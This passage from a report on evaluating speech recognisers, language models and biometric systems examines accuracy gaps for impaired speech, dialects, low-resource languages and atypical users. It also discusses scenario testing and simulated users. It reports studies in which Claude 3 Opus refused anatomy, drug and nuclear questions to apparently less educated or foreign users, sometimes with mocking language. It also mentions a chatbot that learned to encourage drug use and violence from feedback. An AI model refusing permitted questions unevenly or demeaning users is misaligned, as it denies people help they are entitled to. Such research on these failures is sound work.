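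The search also depends on the test data including the people the system fails. If nobody in the data has a tremor, the search cannot reveal that people with tremors are unable to use the system. Data from one such person may reveal the failure, but is not enough to show whether it is typical of a group. Interviews with people who gave up on a system, or with those who help them, can suggest groups that neither the standard nor the data would. The tester still has to recruit enough people from each group to find out whether the problem is real.

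## Accuracy gaps in speech recognisers and language models

Speech recognisers and language models can work worse for some groups even when the test includes everyone and every attempt produces an answer. A recogniser gets more of their words wrong. A language model can misread a user's question, understand it but give a worse answer than other people get, refuse to answer, or talk down to the user. These failures need different remedies. More training text in a dialect should reduce misreading, but it would do little about a model that refuses to discuss anatomy with someone who seems uneducated.

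### Impaired speech

Testers usually report a recogniser's word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Word error rate (WER) treats all words alike. In an example from *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), a speaker says "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser writes "how do you feel exercise", a WER of 20%, and another writes "how to spell exercise", a WER of 40%. The second transcript is more useful despite its higher WER. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a meaning score, fitted to human ratings, which gave the two transcripts 42% and 90%.

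A competition used both measures to evaluate speech recognisers built for people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The data came from the Speech Accessibility Project, which had recorded about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Neither the test speakers nor their sentences appeared in the training data.

| System | WER | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2, unmodified | 17.8% | 75.9% |
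| Whisper large-v3, unmodified | 22.8% | 75.9% |
| Winning entry | 8.1% | 88.4% |

The winning team fine-tuned Parakeet, a public speech recogniser from NVIDIA, on the project's recordings. Its average word error rate (WER) for speakers with Parkinson's disease was 9.6%, but the standard deviation between speakers was 14 percentage points. Since WER cannot be negative, most of these speakers must have had error rates below the average, and a few far above it. The scoring capped each recording's WER at 100%, which may understate the worst results, because WER can exceed 100% when a recogniser adds words that were not spoken.

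About three quarters of those recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease. In the second competition, in 2026, only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets had the disease. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one entry, also based on Parakeet, and reports errors in characters instead of words. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet got 7.5% of characters wrong for new speakers with Parkinson's disease and 20.4% for those with cerebral palsy. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 4.8% and 8.5%, though each group had only about ten people.

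To find out who benefits most, Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how well Whisper transcribed them, then tested Parakeet on sentences not in its fine-tuning data. Sorting by Parakeet's own errors would have exaggerated the improvement, because some people would have been in the worst group only by chance.

| Whisper's character error rate | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Parakeet after fine-tuning |
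|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning removed 41% of the errors in the hardest group and 20% in the easiest. The hardest group's error rate was still 16 times as high as the easiest group's, down from 22 times.

The choice of test sentences also affects the measured error rate. The project asks many people to read the same prompts, so a new speaker may read a sentence that the recogniser has already learned from somebody else. After fine-tuning, the hardest group's error rate is 16.4% when the test includes such sentences and 30.6% when it excludes them. Someone dictating a letter in their own words should expect an error rate closer to 30.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes with no effect on the average made results worse for slow or severely affected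 speakers.

People with impaired speech who speak a language with little speech data are at a double disadvantage. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) describes a project in Akan, a language of Ghana. Fine-tuning removed 21.7% of word errors, compared with 31% and 39% in earlier work on English. The English work started from a better recogniser and used almost a million recordings and shorter phrases.

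### Stuttering and dialect

To test a speech recogniser on people who stutter, a tester first has to decide which transcript is correct. If someone says "you're you're you're a bully", dictation software should write "you're a bully", but a speech therapist needs the repetitions. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 public recognisers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter and scored the output against both kinds of transcript.

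| Recogniser | WER, intended words | WER, every sound spoken |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Canary and Whisper use the words they have already written to predict the next one, which helps them leave out repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps them. Some errors change the meaning. Whisper turned the "bully" into a "bullet", and Canary turned a stuttered "I had therapy" into a remark about a tape. The test found serious mistakes on stuttered speech, but it included no fluent speakers, so it did not measure how much worse recognisers do on stuttered speech than on other speech. Zheng and colleagues had scored each recording against whichever transcript gave fewer errors, which favours the recogniser.

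The usual reference on dialect is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues. They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large on identical phrases, so the recognisers had trouble with the sound of the speech and not only with its vocabulary or grammar. The recordings of the two groups came from different collections, so recording quality may also have contributed to the gap. All five companies have since replaced these systems, so the figures do not describe their current ones.

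### The model misreads the input

A language model usually receives text, so it avoids these problems with sound, but it can still misread a language or dialect that is rare in its training data. If it answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Yoruba, it has the knowledge, so the error must come from reading the Yoruba, connecting it to what the model learned in other languages, or writing the answer.

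An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gave results for five Claude models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Professional translators had translated the questions into 14 languages. The models got between 80.1% and 96.7% of their English score in Hindi, but only 46.1% to 78.9% in Yoruba. Reporting a share of the English score makes weak results look better than they are, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the weakest model scored 80% in English, for instance, its Yoruba score would be 37%, not far above guessing.

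Other languages show similar gaps. *Left Behind* (2026) collected 2,000 responses and found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model designed to cover many languages did worst and replied in a related but wrong language, which is a failure of writing more than of reading. *LoWAgent* (2026) found that models that operate websites for a user did worse in languages with little training text than in English, and Amharic caused the largest drop for most of them. Users cannot discover these problems by asking the model, because *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models listed more supported languages than they could use, and that the list changed when the question was reworded.

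There is less evidence that language models misread English dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and other leading models of 2025 struggled to identify dialects. The paper argues that a model cannot reliably understand a request if it cannot tell whether the user is writing Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English, but this does not follow, since a Londoner can understand an email from Toronto without being able to guess where it came from.

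De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used 100 excerpts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason first, identified features of the dialect with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false detections. But when asked to continue the conversations, all the models used less of the dialect than the human speakers did. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, also describe models that increasingly understand dialects but still write standard, mostly American English, which is a smaller problem for most users than a wrong answer.

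### The model understands but answers worse

Models can nevertheless give more wrong answers to questions in dialect. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of over 1,200 questions on mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Each question has a standard English version and an African American English version written by people. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested newer models on a revised ReDial. The results below are for models that reasoned step by step.

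| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

GPT-5.5's gap is about 37 questions out of 1,200, which means a person writing in the dialect gets about a third more wrong answers.

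Yang used a separate model to check whether paired texts had the same meaning. The model gave tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. The meaning is therefore recoverable, but GPT-5.5 may not have recovered it every time, so misreading could still explain part of the gap.

Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and dialect spellings often produce more of them. Yang tested whether this explains the accuracy gap by making nine smaller models process every question character by character, which removed the difference. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so tokenisation is probably not the main cause.

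The wording of a patient's case can also change a model's medical advice, even when the medical facts stay the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) took just over 200 patient cases, some from Reddit and others written by GPT-4, and altered each in nine ways. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model then gave the patient advice based on each version. Models may give different advice even when asked the same thing twice, so the researchers measured changes beyond that variation.

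| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra patients wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, presumably because other errors became less common. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would therefore miss that more patients were getting too little care. In a separate test on 1,333 cases, including simulated consultations, altering the text lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by about 7 points. Even putting everything in lower case, which leaves the words unchanged, had this effect.

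Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, ran a related test on five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in many versions, which varied in language (English or Chinese), formality, use of medical terms and clarity of structure. The models answered nearly every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in 230 answers. But when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, all five models left out more information, such as the reasons behind the advice or when to see a doctor.

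This is good evidence that the models gave worse answers to questions they understood. The effect is small, though, at 0.12 points on a five-point scale of missing information, compared with a difference of 0.79 between the best and worst models. Colloquial language made no difference to this score, and Chinese questions generally got slightly fuller answers than English ones. Xu and colleagues also instructed the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone. This reduced omissions by about 8% for Claude and about 6% for Qwen, but made them slightly worse for DeepSeek.

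People who write in a second language may get less help with their writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real users' Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. Improving one aspect of the prompt by one level was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

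The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they mirrored poor organisation and a limited vocabulary. A person who asks for help with an email may get back some of the weaknesses they wanted to remove. Part of the loss may come from the requests themselves, since "content" includes how well the user develops an idea, and an undeveloped request may warrant a less detailed answer. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.55).

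### The model refuses or talks down to the user

If two users ask a question in exactly the same words, misreading cannot explain why a model answers one of them less accurately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose invented biographies led Claude 3 Opus to refuse more questions, also measured accuracy. They gave 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions to Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B.

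On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, the effect was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Country of origin mattered less for educated users, though Claude was less accurate for Iranians than when it was given no user biography.

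Only Claude refused more often because of the biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some imitated broken English. Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy and drugs from certain less educated or foreign users, but answered the same questions for other people.

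Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, and Claude may have treated some of them as prompts to role-play. Few people introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can collect the same facts. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on 2026 models. There were almost no refusals in Xu and colleagues' test, which is encouraging, but their questions were low-risk and only the wording hinted at the user's background.

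### Do these tests measure dialect or bad rewriting?

Many of these experiments use a program to rewrite text in a dialect. The program can produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would write, and a model may do badly on them because they are strange. Comparing the model's results on the rewritten and original questions would then exaggerate the harm to real speakers.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) is open to this objection. It converted standard questions into several dialects and examined the ones a model had answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, accuracy on these questions was 7 to 20 points lower in Singaporean and African American English.

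Choosing the questions this way also causes a drop in measured accuracy. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would get 70% right, including 10% by luck. If any rewording makes it guess again, only a quarter of the lucky answers would still be right, so its accuracy on the chosen questions would fall from 100% to 89% even if dialect made no difference. Comparing accuracy on all the questions avoids this problem, and the study found smaller drops when it did so.

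The objection does not apply to ReDial, because people wrote its dialect questions. It is also weak against Gourabathina and colleagues' results for typing errors, spaces and lower case, because simple rules produced those changes. It is stronger against their results for dramatic and hesitant versions, which Llama 3 8B wrote. Zhou and colleagues' prompts are all machine translations. People who checked 100 of them gave them 4.1 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so lost meaning may explain some of the worse answers.

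Yang's test has a different weakness, because GPT-5 mini corrected the grammar of some of the standard questions, which could have made them easier. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.5's gap was slightly larger on logic and planning, where Yang's edits mainly changed layout, wording and capital letters.

Using real messages would avoid rewriting, but they rarely come with a matching standard version or an agreed answer. Xu and colleagues compared their results with those from 300 real health posts and found that the models ranked in a similar order. This supports the ranking, but it does not show that real users with little medical knowledge get less complete answers. An easier check would be to have the same program reword each question in standard English. If accuracy fell as much as it did for the dialect version, the cause would be the rewriting rather than the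 dialect.

### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

As with biometric systems, an accuracy gap can shrink when measured as the difference between two error rates but grow when measured as their ratio. According to Zheng and colleagues, between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell threefold for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow, and fivefold for people without it. If the rates had started at 30% and 10%, they would have ended at 10% and 2%. The difference would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, while the ratio would have grown from 3 to 5.

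Translation has improved more for languages with little training text than for languages with plenty. *M-GATE* (2026) tested translation with 82 model configurations and compared the scores by release date. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with plenty, which narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The languages with plenty of text had little room to improve, but the distance from a perfect score also shrank by a smaller share for them, 17% compared with 27%. The best recent models reach about 0.74.

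Anthropic's earlier figures fit this pattern. The gap between Hindi and Yoruba was 34 points for the model with the lowest scores in both languages and 18 points for the one with the highest. Anthropic now reports results for Claude Fable 5.2 and other current models on a different test, so comparing the old and new figures cannot show how much the gap has changed.

The accuracy gap for English dialects shows little sign of narrowing. In Yang's results, the gap in percentage points has no clear relation to accuracy, and the two most accurate models in the table have the largest relative increase in wrong answers. These results compare different models tested at one time, so they are weaker evidence than a series of releases, but they show that a model can score above 90% and still have a gap.

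A new release can also fail to improve results for the people who need it most. Whisper large-v3 made more word errors on impaired speech than large-v2 and preserved the meaning no better. Fine-tuning on recordings of impaired speech helped far more, and it removed the largest share of errors for the speakers who were hardest to transcribe. This is direct evidence that training on examples from poorly served users can reduce a gap. Nobody has yet been able to test this properly for twins.

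## Choosing test subjects, simulated users and test settings

A test can reveal a gap between groups only if it includes people from those groups or a good substitute for them. The result also depends on the tasks people are given. NIST's tests on stored photographs, the passport trial in booths and Anthropic's analysis of real conversations measure different things, and a result from one is often a poor predictor of results from the others.

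### Three types of evaluation

Mansfield and Wayman followed earlier work at NIST in dividing biometric tests into three types:

- A technology evaluation runs competing algorithms on the same stored samples.
- A scenario evaluation has recruited people use a complete system in a setting that models the real application.
- An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, with its actual users.

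Each has a close counterpart in AI.

| Type | Counterpart in AI | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Stored benchmark questions or recordings | Which model does better on identical inputs | Whether people can get what they need from the model |
| Scenario | Recruited people doing set tasks with a chatbot | How often people succeed with the system, and where they go wrong | How people behave when the problem is their own |
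| Operational | Analysis of real conversations | What users ask for, and how often visible problems occur | Whether many of the answers were right, or why some people stay away |

Anyone can repeat a technology evaluation and get the same result, because the samples are fixed. Mansfield and Wayman required samples that the developers had not seen. AI testers find this hard to guarantee, since published benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data. Operational evaluations are generally not repeatable, and the tester may not know who was really at the sensor. Chat logs have a similar weakness, because they seldom record whether a user was really ill or whether the advice helped.

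Scenario evaluations can find failures that tests on stored samples miss. The US Department of Homeland Security has run a series called Biometric Technology Rallies at a test site in Maryland. In 2018, 364 volunteers made 12 assessments of systems each, for a total of 4,368. Biometric Update's *DHS very pleased with biometric technology rally results, will drive future R&D* quoted the department's conclusion that matching errors had fallen greatly but many systems still failed to capture images quickly and reliably.

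The 2022 rally paired each of four camera systems with each of ten matching algorithms, with 575 participants, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. This design helps locate faults. If one camera's pictures of a person fail with every algorithm, the camera is probably responsible.

An organisation can also run different types of test in sequence. The National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes how Walt Disney World put entry systems through laboratory, technology and scenario tests before an operational evaluation.

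### Who volunteers and who stays away

Mansfield and Wayman wanted the people in a scenario evaluation to resemble the system's future users. The best way is to pick them at random from those users, but testers usually have to rely on volunteers. Mansfield and Wayman warned that volunteers may underrepresent people with unusual features, people with regular jobs and disabled people. Those who object most strongly to the technology are unlikely to volunteer. Some volunteers also drop out between enrolment and the test.

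Testers were allowed to select unevenly from the volunteers so that the test would not under-represent people already known to have problems. They then have to weight the results to get a rate for the whole population.

Suppose 5% of a system's users have a tremor. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 of them, so the tester recruits 300 instead. The system fails 60 of these 300 people (20%) and 14 of the other 700 (2%). The raw failure rate of 7.4% (74 out of 1,000) is too high for the user population because the test includes six times as many people with tremors as a random sample would. Weighting each group by its share of users gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. The passport trial avoided this problem by reporting its extra disabled participants separately.

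Weighting the results cannot correct for groups missing from the sample. It also works only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of the group, which is doubtful when the test requires travel. People with a tremor who can cross a city to reach a test centre may have milder tremors than those who cannot. Online recruitment removes the journey but leaves out people who are not confident with computers, and a chatbot may serve these people worst.

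Test subjects' motivation also matters. Mansfield and Wayman noted that bored volunteers may experiment or become careless. Someone paid to ask a chatbot about an invented illness has less reason to read the reply closely than someone with chest pain. But someone with chest pain may be too frightened to read it closely, so it is hard to predict whether the test will overestimate or underestimate how well real users would do.

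### A scenario test of self-enrolment

The Home Office wants visitors and migrants to record their own faces and fingerprints before they travel to Britain. Its *Biometric self-enrolment feasibility trials* (2022) describes a test of whether people could do this without supervision. In late 2021, 545 people came to a venue in Manchester. Staff first took their fingerprints and photographs with existing equipment, as references. The participants then tried phone apps and self-service kiosks. The trial included 14 kiosks from five suppliers, and 13 apps on almost 100 phones.

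All five kiosk suppliers had completion rates above 90%, and the best reached 97%. People typically needed about two minutes. The apps varied much more, and people failed to complete the process more often. When software searched 2.7 million images for each participant's passport photograph, it missed about 1% of faces from the best kiosk and 2% from the best app, often because the person had changed a lot since the photograph was taken.

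The results also varied between groups. Fingerprint capture succeeded less often with older people and people less used to technology. The success rate for face capture varied between ethnic groups by 5% on the best kiosk and 25% on the worst.

The difference between 5% and 25% suggests that kiosk design matters a great deal, since the same pool of people used the kiosks in the same room. The exact figures are less certain because the Home Office tried to recruit equal numbers from each demographic group but could not. Only 8% of the participants, about 44 people, were Black, so two failed captures among them would create a gap of nearly five points.

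The kiosks also ran software to detect attacks, such as someone holding up a photograph of another person. Its most common error with faces was flagging a genuine participant, often because of their hair or something they wore other than glasses. The rate of this error in real use will therefore depend on how travellers dress. A trial with few participants in headscarves, for example, could not give a useful error rate for people who wear them.

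The setting was also favourable because the Home Office standardised the lighting and background and briefed participants before they began. These controls made the comparison between suppliers fairer, but someone using an app at home would have neither good lighting nor a briefing. The Home Office chose participants to reflect the British public, although the intended users are people coming to Britain from elsewhere. The trial is therefore better evidence about which designs work than about how many travellers would fail.

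### A field study of food rations

The eastern Indian state of Jharkhand began to require ration-card holders to prove their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, when they collected subsidised food from the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effects in real use, partly through a randomised experiment. Randomisation makes the areas without the requirement a fair guide to what would have happened in the other areas without it. Ordinary operational data lack such a comparison.

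Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* reports that authentication alone did not reduce leakage (food that fails to reach the people entitled to it) or improve beneficiaries' experience. Exclusion rose by 2.4%, mainly among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar numbers when the reform began. People also made more wasted trips to collect food, presumably because authentication failed.

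If the 2.4% means 2.4 households in every 100, the effect on unlinked households must have been much larger. For instance, if a quarter of households had been unlinked and all the extra exclusion fell on them, almost 10% of them would have been excluded. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the fingerprint matcher, because a household without a link never reaches the comparison stage. In biometric terms, this exclusion resembles a failure to enrol.

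Between 2016 and 2018 the state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reported a sample survey which found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards had belonged to genuine households. A tester who analysed only ration-shop transactions would miss these families, since they no longer had a card to present.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020), Drèze, Khera and Somanchi disputed the economists' wider conclusions about corruption, but both sides agreed that compulsory authentication alone had caused harm without a benefit. In later policy advice, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommended safeguards against exclusion, including an offline fallback. A household with a fallback can still eat when the scanner fails, so the same authentication error rate does much less damage.

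### Models alone and people using models

Most AI benchmarks are technology evaluations, in which the tester gives a model a complete, well-written question and marks the answer. Real users may leave out important details and misunderstand or reject correct answers, but they may also notice and correct the model's mistakes. A person with a chatbot can therefore do worse or better than the chatbot alone.

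*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two language models alone, people alone and people who could consult a model on 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The last group held 7,336 conversations with the models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them, and the two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

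It is important to include a comparison group without a chatbot, because people who answer 60% of questions correctly with one might have managed 40% or 60% without it. The model's benchmark score doesn't measure this difference. It also hides differences between users, because the model is tested on the same well-phrased questions rather than on what each user would write. A person who finds it hard to describe symptoms in writing may get much less from a model than its score suggests.

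### An election test and the version people use

How testers access a model can become a point of dispute, as a test before the American midterm elections of November 2026 shows. Gardner (2026) describes the study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

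McQue (2026) reported these results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers had done part of the work through Anthropic's developer interface (API), which lets a program send questions to the model without using the consumer website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

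The objection is plausible in general. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, published by Proof News in 2024, found that the consumer versions of Meta AI and Gemini gave stock answers, uninformative but not inaccurate, to questions that their APIs had answered wrongly. AlgorithmWatch, which has also tested chatbots on elections, argues that investigations through an API cannot be fully realistic. But the nonprofit's comparison is direct evidence about Claude in 2026, and Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been off. Publishing the paired answers would settle the matter.

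Anthropic's own election test, described in *Election safeguards update*, had very different results. It used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). The test measures whether Claude helps with legitimate requests and declines harmful ones, so a willing, polite answer with the wrong registration deadline might well pass. A model could therefore score near 100% and still make factual errors often.

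The nonprofit's averages also hid a gap between languages. From September, the researchers asked Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An error rate calculated only from completed answers would omit all of these cases.

NPR also ran something closer to a scenario test, although journalists played the voters. They posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When pressed, often by a voter claiming to be in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative personas. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

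Anthropic answered that, in a sample from late September, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included requests for whom or what to vote for. That figure helps estimate how many people such a failure could reach, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. NPR's test shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate the number of people affected, a tester has to know both how often people make the request and how often the chatbot then fails.

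### Why the 2002 rules rejected artificial samples

Mansfield and Wayman did not accept artificial images, or new images made by altering real ones, as best practice. Testers may want to use such images when they cannot recruit enough people. Mansfield and Wayman conceded that artificial images would improve a technology evaluation's internal validity, meaning that differences in the results come only from the factors under study, because the tester controls everything in the picture. But they thought external validity, meaning how well the results hold in the real application, would probably suffer. The test would also tend to be biased when a system models images much as the program that generated them does.

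Many AI testers now use a language model to play the user. This simulator and the tested model have usually learned from similar text, so the simulator will seldom write like an atypical user unless asked to, and even then it may fall back on a stereotype. This makes the test least realistic for atypical users, the group for whom testing is most needed.

Simulating users is still worthwhile, partly because a program can hold thousands of conversations overnight at low cost. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting people from small or hard-to-reach groups is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Simulation also protects privacy because it avoids collecting personal data from participants, such as the biometric data that the Home Office may keep for up to six years.

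The best reason to use simulated users is safety. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated susceptible users, it learned to encourage drug use and violence. Nobody could responsibly repeat that experiment with people struggling with addiction. For failures of this kind, a tester may have to choose between simulating users and waiting for harm to appear in real use.

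### Simulated shoppers compared with real ones

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people on the same tasks from τ-Bench. In this benchmark, a user asks an AI agent for help with an online order, such as returning an item. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gives the user all the required information.

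The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is older than the benchmark and so could not have been trained on it. The researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o also simulating the user. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average success rate with simulated users is 50% by design. People in four countries then each attempted four tasks.

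The last column below shows how far success rates with simulated users were from those with people. The researchers took the absolute difference at each level of difficulty and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of attempts.

| Users aged 18–34 | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
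| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The simulated users' 50% success rate is very close to that of white Americans who speak standard English, and 9 points above that of Black Americans who speak African American English. This dialect gap in the US was statistically significant, unlike the differences between countries, and it grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for the standard English speakers and 33.4% for the African American English speakers, although only 22 of the latter were in that age group. Because the researchers recruited by both race and dialect, their effects can't be separated in this study.

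Even where the averages agree, simulated results can be wrong for individual tasks. Americans as a whole succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that simulated users always failed, and on only 39.0% of the tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a 17% chance of five failures in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably only hard. Even a perfect simulator would appear to underestimate success on those tasks. Chance also adds to the average gap, because each group in the table made only about 27 attempts at each level. Neither problem explains why the gap was larger for some groups than for others, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results and most groups were about the same size.

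The choice of simulator also changed the score, so a developer could gain almost nine points without improving the agent. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Simulated users were also too polite and asked too many questions. About 39% of their messages contained a word or phrase such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 20% of people's. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people, and the user alone for 40% and 62%, respectively.

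A developer who relied on simulation would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping people who misunderstand it. A failure still counts when the user made the mistake, just as it does when someone places a finger badly on a scanner. However, some of the mistakes may reflect the test setting, since the participants were following written instructions for orders that were not their own.

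### Imitating narrow groups

Amin and colleagues argue that models can estimate a group's opinions better than a few people can. They asked models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, then compared each estimate with the answers of at least 50 people from that group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average opinion of three to five women.

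The mathematics explains both the result and its limits. If a share p of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of k randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. A model's error has two parts:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much its estimates change from one attempt to the next. Models give similar answers each time, so their variance is small and most of the error is bias.

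Suppose 30% of the group finds a comment toxic and the model's estimates average 50%. The model's squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. One person's opinion has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so averaging five people's opinions reduces the error to 0.042, about the same as the model's. Averaging 50 people's opinions reduces it to 0.004, but the model's error stays near 0.04 even after 50 repeated queries, because repetition does not remove bias. Matching three to five people is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since it means a typical error of 20 to 26 percentage points for a comment like this one.

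Bias is likely to be larger for groups that appear less often in the training data. Amin and colleagues tested this on the safety dataset, in which about 100 people rated each of 350 conversations. One model's error rose steadily as the group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. In the toxicity data, people were better than most models at judging how the views of men and non-binary people differed from one comment to the next.

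The trend with specificity may look steeper than it is. Among 100 raters, a narrow subgroup might contain only ten people, so their average is an uncertain estimate of the group's opinion. If p is 30%, that uncertainty would add about 0.02 to the squared error, even for a perfect model. A fairer test would recruit as many people from the narrow group as from the broad one. The study also concerns opinions, and a model that estimates a group's opinions correctly may still write nothing like its members.

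### When simulated users do what they say

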